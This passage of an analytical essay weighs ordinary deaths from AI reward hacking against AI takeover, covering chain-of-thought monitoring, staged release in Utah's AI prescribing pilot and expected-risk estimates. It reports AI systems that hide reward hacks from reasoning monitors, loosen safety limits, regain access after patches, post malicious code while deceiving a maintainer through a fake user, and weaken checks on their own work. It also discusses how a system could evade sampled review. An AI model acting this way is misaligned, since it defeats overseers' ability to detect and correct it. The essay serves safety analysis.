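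### Penalising what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers search it for signs of cheating. Developers may also want to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a Google model's written reasoning.

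Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related language in the model's reasoning fell by 61 percent over a small training run. But features of the model's solutions that usually go with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant.

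Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them in its reasoning. If the features of its solutions track the real number of shortcuts, it took about 126 at the end and didn't mention 46 of them. Someone reading the reasoning would have seen shortcuts fall from 89 to 80 while the true number rose by about a quarter.

The run was small and didn't produce a released model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The direction of the effect matches earlier OpenAI research that Rogero cites, in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to conceal their intentions. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

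A model's written reasoning may not stay informative for long, even if developers leave it alone. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. The paper predicts that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models become more intelligent. OpenAI has also studied models that reason about how people are grading or overseeing them, which a model would need to do to get around a monitor.

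### Limits that a score cannot trade away

A speed limiter on the delivery van would work even if the designers had chosen the points badly. Hurrying would still be worth a tenth of a point, but the van couldn't exceed the limit. A maximum dose built into an insulin pump works the same way. The people who set these limits need to know which outcomes are too dangerous to allow, but they don't have to predict what the software will learn to exploit.

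Utah's 2026 prescribing pilot uses a limit of this kind. Adults there can get a first prescription for acne from an AI system made by Nolla Health, without seeing a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) permits only the service described in the company's proposal.

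Such limits don't prevent harm from the actions they allow. The acne system could choose the wrong cream, or treat a more serious condition as acne. Limits also have to be ones the system can't change or bypass. The coding agent in Marklund and colleagues' power grid example loosened the safety limits itself, and OpenAI's models regained access to a system that OpenAI had just patched. Against a far more capable system, a mechanical limiter or a separate chip is safer than a software setting, though the system might still persuade someone to remove it.

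### What Utah's stages can detect

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how Nolla Health is releasing its system in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. The system advances only if it agrees with physicians 95 percent of the time, it causes no serious adverse events and the state approves in writing.

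The table shows how likely each group is to include at least one serious injury, for different true rates.

| True rate of serious injury | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 patients | Expected injuries in a million patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10 |

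If none of the 500 patients suffers a serious injury, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 170. By the same calculation, ruling out a death rate of one in a million would take about 3 million patients without a death, which is more than the number of adults in Utah.

The first 100 patients provide even less information about injuries than the table suggests, because physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone. A clean record at this stage reflects the AI and the physicians together. Only the later stages show what happens when the AI acts alone.

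Reviewing prescriptions is more informative than counting injuries, because mistakes are more common. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake in 1 percent of cases, and one in 100 of those mistakes leads to a serious injury. The injury rate is then 1 in 10,000, so among 500 patients there would probably be no serious injuries but about five dangerous mistakes, which a careful physician could find. However, five disagreements in 500 cases is 99 percent agreement, so the system would easily meet its target. Reviewers therefore have to assess how dangerous each disagreement was, not just count the disagreements.

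Agreement with physicians is also a proxy. If the company tuned the system to increase agreement, and the physicians saw only the face scans and questionnaires that the AI saw, the AI and the physicians could miss the same things. Nothing suggests that this has happened. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah's pilots also have outside evaluators, who could look for faults that the company's own target does not capture.

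The pilot is probably safe mainly because acne creams seldom cause serious harm. The same stages would be much less reassuring for riskier drugs. An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. According to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients live and the next 1,000 afterwards. If the true death rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be only a 12 percent chance of seeing a death among those 1,250 patients.

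Staged release assumes that a system will behave in the next stage as it did in the last. This is reasonable for an acne program, but not for a system that can detect when reviewers are checking every case. Random sampling helps if the system misbehaves often. If reviewers check a random 10 percent of cases, they have a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one of ten bad acts. But a takeover might need only one decisive act, which reviewers would miss 90 percent of the time.

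### Measuring outcomes after release

Rare faults that pass through every stage can still be found later if someone measures an outcome the system was not trained on. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health-spending algorithm by comparing its scores with how ill patients were. A delivery company could likewise count injuries.

Developers should keep at least part of the outcome out of the training score. If they reward a chatbot when users report feeling better a month later, the chatbot may learn to influence what users report. A second measure that nobody optimises makes this easier to catch.

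Measuring outcomes is the safeguard best suited to deaths spread thinly over many users, although, unlike a limiter, it works only after some people have died. Waiting for the outcome is useless against a takeover, so measuring smaller warning signs is more promising there. *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild*, Transluce's study of real coding sessions, found agents that weakened checks on their own work, which matters for both dangers. Those agents left evidence in their transcripts, but a system that understood its overseers might avoid leaving any.

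### Which safeguards serve both dangers

| Safeguard | Against ordinary deaths | Against takeover | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying near the starting model | Useful if that model is safe | Weak | Cheating behind honest-looking reasoning |
| Training against the worst plausible score | Useful in familiar situations | Weak | Situations the reference policy never reached |
| Harder tests | Useful | Useful until the system finds subtler exploits | Cheats the tests can't see |
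| Inoculation prompting | Little use | Promising, with known gaps | Bad behaviour that needs a trigger |
| Penalising written reasoning | Little use, possibly harmful | Harmful | Intent to cheat |
| Independent limits | Strong within their scope | Strong only if the system can't remove them | Harm within the limits |
| Staged release | Catches common faults | Weak against a system that waits | Rare faults and delayed misbehaviour |
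| Measuring outcomes | Strong with enough users | Too late, except for warning signs | Harms nobody measures |

Independent limits seem most likely to work against both dangers, because they work without anyone knowing a system's goals or how it will exploit its reward. They are also the easiest safeguard to justify when takeover seems unlikely, since a dose limit, for example, is worth having even without that risk. Their weakness is that general-purpose agents are useful largely because they have broad access, and restricting them to a short list of permitted actions would remove much of that value.

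Removing visible failures is most dangerous when developers use the same signal to train a model and to judge whether the training worked. In Google's run, the penalty acted on the model's reasoning, so the reasoning looked cleaner. Researchers found the silent hacks because they also examined the solutions. Developers can likewise check a fix with evidence that they didn't use to make it and that the model has no obvious reason to recognise as a test.

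## How much attention each danger deserves

Some safeguards work against only one of the two dangers, so developers and governments have to decide how much money and time to give each danger. The number of people who might die matters to that decision, as do the strength of the evidence, the chance of recovering from a mistake, and the amount of work already going into a fix.

### Comparing the dangers

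| | Ordinary failures | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence so far | Faults documented in deployed systems; deaths plausible or alleged, none proved to result from reward hacking | Some of the steps seen in experiments and incidents; no takeover |
| People at risk | Patients, users and bystanders, usually a few at a time | Possibly everyone |
| Capability required | Simple software is enough | Enough to defeat human control |
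| Speed | Seconds in a car, years on a feed | Disputed, from days to decades |
| Can people reverse the harm? | They can't undo deaths, but they can repair the system | No, by definition |
| Pressure for repair | Lawsuits, recalls and lost customers, if someone notices the harm | Mostly voluntary caution and a few new laws |

The evidence for ordinary failures is much stronger than the evidence for takeover, because investigators have found the faults in systems that people use every day. But the absence of a takeover so far is weak evidence that one is unlikely. No system yet seems to have been capable of one, so nobody has been able to observe whether a capable system would attempt it.

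Companies face varying pressure to fix the causes of deaths from reward hacking. A company whose robotaxi kills a pedestrian faces investigators, a recall and probably a lawsuit, but one whose software slightly raises the death rate among millions of patients may face none of these, because no family can show that the software caused a death. The pressure to prevent a takeover is weaker still, since nobody could sue afterwards and a cautious company may lose business to a less cautious one beforehand. The usual argument that society already deals with ordinary failures therefore applies much better to robotaxi crashes than to deaths spread thinly over many users.

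### Christiano's forecast

According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Paul Christiano, who described in 2019 how people could lose control of AI, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of takeover within three years. He said the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

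In Patel's podcast *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year at the current pace. If takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that he puts the chance of takeover well above 30 percent once unslowed development has produced superintelligence.

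The forecast rests partly on the concern that models are learning to game their grading, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano cited a Claude agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. To complete its challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, then used a fake user to persuade the project's human maintainer that the code was reasonable.

The best argument for acting on such a forecast is that people would not get a second chance. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, someone could steal its methods and race ahead. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private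 citizen and that few people shared his view of a pause.

These probabilities are one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. Other researchers disagree about the timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. That difference changes the risk by a factor of two or three. Disagreement about what superintelligence would lead to could change it far more, since someone who thinks it would lead to takeover one time in a thousand would put the risk hundreds of times lower than Christiano does.

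### The case for institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to improve quickly and transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit this transformation more than progress in AI's abilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want a broad range of defences, of which aligning AI with human wishes is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

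Resilience helps whatever caused the failure. A hospital with backup power and paper procedures can get through a blackout caused by a reward-hacking agent, a criminal or a storm. Resilience also helps against models that no careful developer controls, and Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They also see excessive caution as harmful, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

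Kapoor and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents attempted open-ended research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Christiano's view changed partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin. Both sets of evidence can be right, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. The dispute is about whether progress on checkable problems will carry over to open-ended work, such as running a company or overthrowing a government.

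Slow institutions are a weaker defence against a system that can act without approval. A new drug needs a regulator's approval before it can be sold, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without anyone's approval. Reforming institutions also takes years, and Christiano doubts people have that long. If he is wrong about the timing, the reforms would still reduce deaths from ordinary failures, while a pause in algorithm research would do little for a patient whom today's software ranks too low.

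### Small failures that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether the two dangers are separate enough to treat as rivals. The paper distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A decisive risk comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, while an accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse.

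Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a story set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and rights violations have already damaged trust and the economy when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, disinformation makes it harder to restore order, governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

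Modest damage to each of several defences can make collapse much more likely. Suppose three independent defences stand between a crisis and a collapse, and each fails in 1 percent of crises. All three then fail in one crisis in a million. If years of ordinary AI failures weaken each defence until it fails in 10 percent of crises, all three fail in one crisis in a thousand, which makes collapse a thousand times more likely.

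One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's economies and supply chains are far more closely connected, so a local failure can spread worldwide, as COVID-19 did. That supports the idea of a global collapse, but it doesn't show that people could never recover. Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small effects will combine. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength because it is realistic, and proposes monitoring for signs that important systems are close to failing. But until someone can identify those signs, the theory is little help in deciding which small failures to fix first.

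Many of the deaths that reward hacking might cause would not accumulate in this way. For example, a sepsis alert that misses one patient does not make a power cut more dangerous. The theory gives more reason to worry about faults that weaken a shared defence, such as feeds that make people distrust accurate warnings, or coding agents that fake safety tests on software for the power grid.

Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, for decisive risks, and a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for similar breadth in research. In their review of 383 papers on AI safety, the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with what they call undesirable behaviour, which includes AI systems that tamper with their own rewards.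 They conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and that equating it with existential risk may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the extinction arguments against safety measures in general.

The review's method favoured this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched mainly for peer-reviewed work, stopped at 1 November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of takeover happens. They acknowledge these limits and write that they don't want to diminish work on existential risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and others. The advice about framing seems sound, since a hospital manager can support testing for reward hacks without believing in takeover. But defining the field more broadly doesn't settle how to divide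 its budget.

### The expected-deaths arithmetic

One way to divide a budget is to multiply the probability of each harm by its size. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that a takeover kills all 8 billion people within the next ten years:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths.

Nobody knows how many people die from ordinary reward hacking and other proxy failures. If the number is 10,000 a year, or 100,000 over the same ten years, the takeover figure of 8 million is 80 times larger. The two would be equal only if the chance of takeover were 1 in 80,000. To match 8 million, ordinary failures would have to kill 800,000 people a year, more than die by suicide worldwide.

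By this reasoning, takeover deserves attention even from someone who thinks it very unlikely, and even if it wouldn't kill everyone. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he does not assume extinction. A 10 percent chance of a takeover that killed one person in ten would still mean 80 million expected deaths.

The probability of takeover is the least reliable number in this comparison. Kasirzadeh notes that estimates of existential risk depend on data that may be scarce or unreliable for events without precedent. A single figure can also hide what a person believes. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that the chance of takeover is one in a million, but gives a 10 percent chance to the pessimists' estimate of 1 percent. The average is almost exactly 0.1 percent, and nearly all of the 8 million expected deaths come from the pessimists' estimate.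 A colleague who gives that estimate a 1 percent chance of being right would get about 800,000 expected deaths, and neither analyst could show that the other was wrong.

The figure for ordinary failures is a guess too. The true number could be zero, judging by the public evidence, and some of the same systems save lives. The two totals may also overlap, because ordinary failures make a collapse more likely, if Kasirzadeh is right.

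Even if we knew both totals exactly, we would not know where money would do the most good. If $100 million spent on testing medical software and chatbots would prevent 2 percent of the 100,000 ordinary deaths, it would save 2,000 people. To save as many expected lives, the same money spent on takeover would have to reduce the risk by one part in 4,000, from 0.1 percent to 0.099975 percent. Nobody could measure such a small change, or even be sure that the risk had gone down. For example, penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning might look like progress but make a takeover harder to prevent. When money is spent on ordinary failures, someone can often check whether it worked.

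The arithmetic therefore justifies substantial spending on preventing takeover, but not ignoring ordinary failures until that problem is solved. This is because the first few projects against either danger are likely to achieve more than the hundredth.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial. Britain's House of Lords likewise said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

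Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. These effects then take attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the talk had caused the investment. ChatGPT could have caused both, by attracting investors and frightening people at the same time. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risks, but the objection about causation stands without relying on anyone's neutrality.)

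Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

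The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm rose too, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

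In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. The difference did not appear in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

These survey experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least during a survey. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while a legislature has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

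California lawmakers managed to work on both dangers. Their law on catastrophic AI risks, which would not cover most single deaths, came into force in the same month as their law on companion chatbots and suicide. This is only one small example, and nobody can know whether the chatbot law would have been stronger without the law on catastrophic risks.

### Do small failures give useful warning?

If small failures lead people to fix the underlying fault, work to prevent ordinary deaths also protects against takeover. The cases so far are mixed on whether small failures lead to such fixes.

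The best example of repair came from Uber, which removed the braking delay itself after the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Facebook also partly addressed the cause when it stopped its ranking score from rewarding angry reactions.

In other cases the fix removed only the symptom, or failed to remove even that. OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model flatter users, but the version it restored may have had a milder form of the same fault. Incidents continued after Waymo's school-bus recall. Meta's settlement limits teenagers' time on its apps but keeps the ranked feed as the default. OpenAI's models found a new way to pass messages within days of a patch.

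Uber had two advantages that AI developers often lack. Its engineers had written the delay, so they could find and delete it, and investigators had a second-by-second log of what the software did. OpenAI's models learned to look for ways around restrictions during training, so there was no written instruction to delete, and blocking one route did not remove the tendency.

Commercial pressure has a similar limit. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought there was about a 70 percent chance that the cheating and overselling he saw in coding agents would be greatly reduced within a year, because customers dislike it. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge. Research on controlling AI is often this hard to judge. Commercial pressure could therefore reduce cheating and overselling in agents that write billing software without doing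 so in agents that help with safety research.

Greenblatt also describes how fixing reward hacking could favor models that hide it. Companies keep the training methods that produce models customers find well behaved. Customers would approve of a model that has learned to be honest, but also of one that still games its training and hides this in use. Each round of complaints and fixes removes the models that cheat visibly, and developers could mistake this for steady improvement. This is still a hypothesis, but Google's training run, in which a model mentioned fewer of its shortcuts without taking fewer, shows how developers could make that mistake.

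Small failures are still worth investigating, because they are almost the only evidence anyone has about how these systems behave outside tests. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, judged it to be more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full takeover. Others may judge that distance differently, but an incident like this at least gives developers something specific to fix.

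According to Patel, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for only the next few generations of models. He also told Patel that fixing the companies' security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. He sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. If he is right, a developer that waits for a fatal accident before starting this work may not finish in time.
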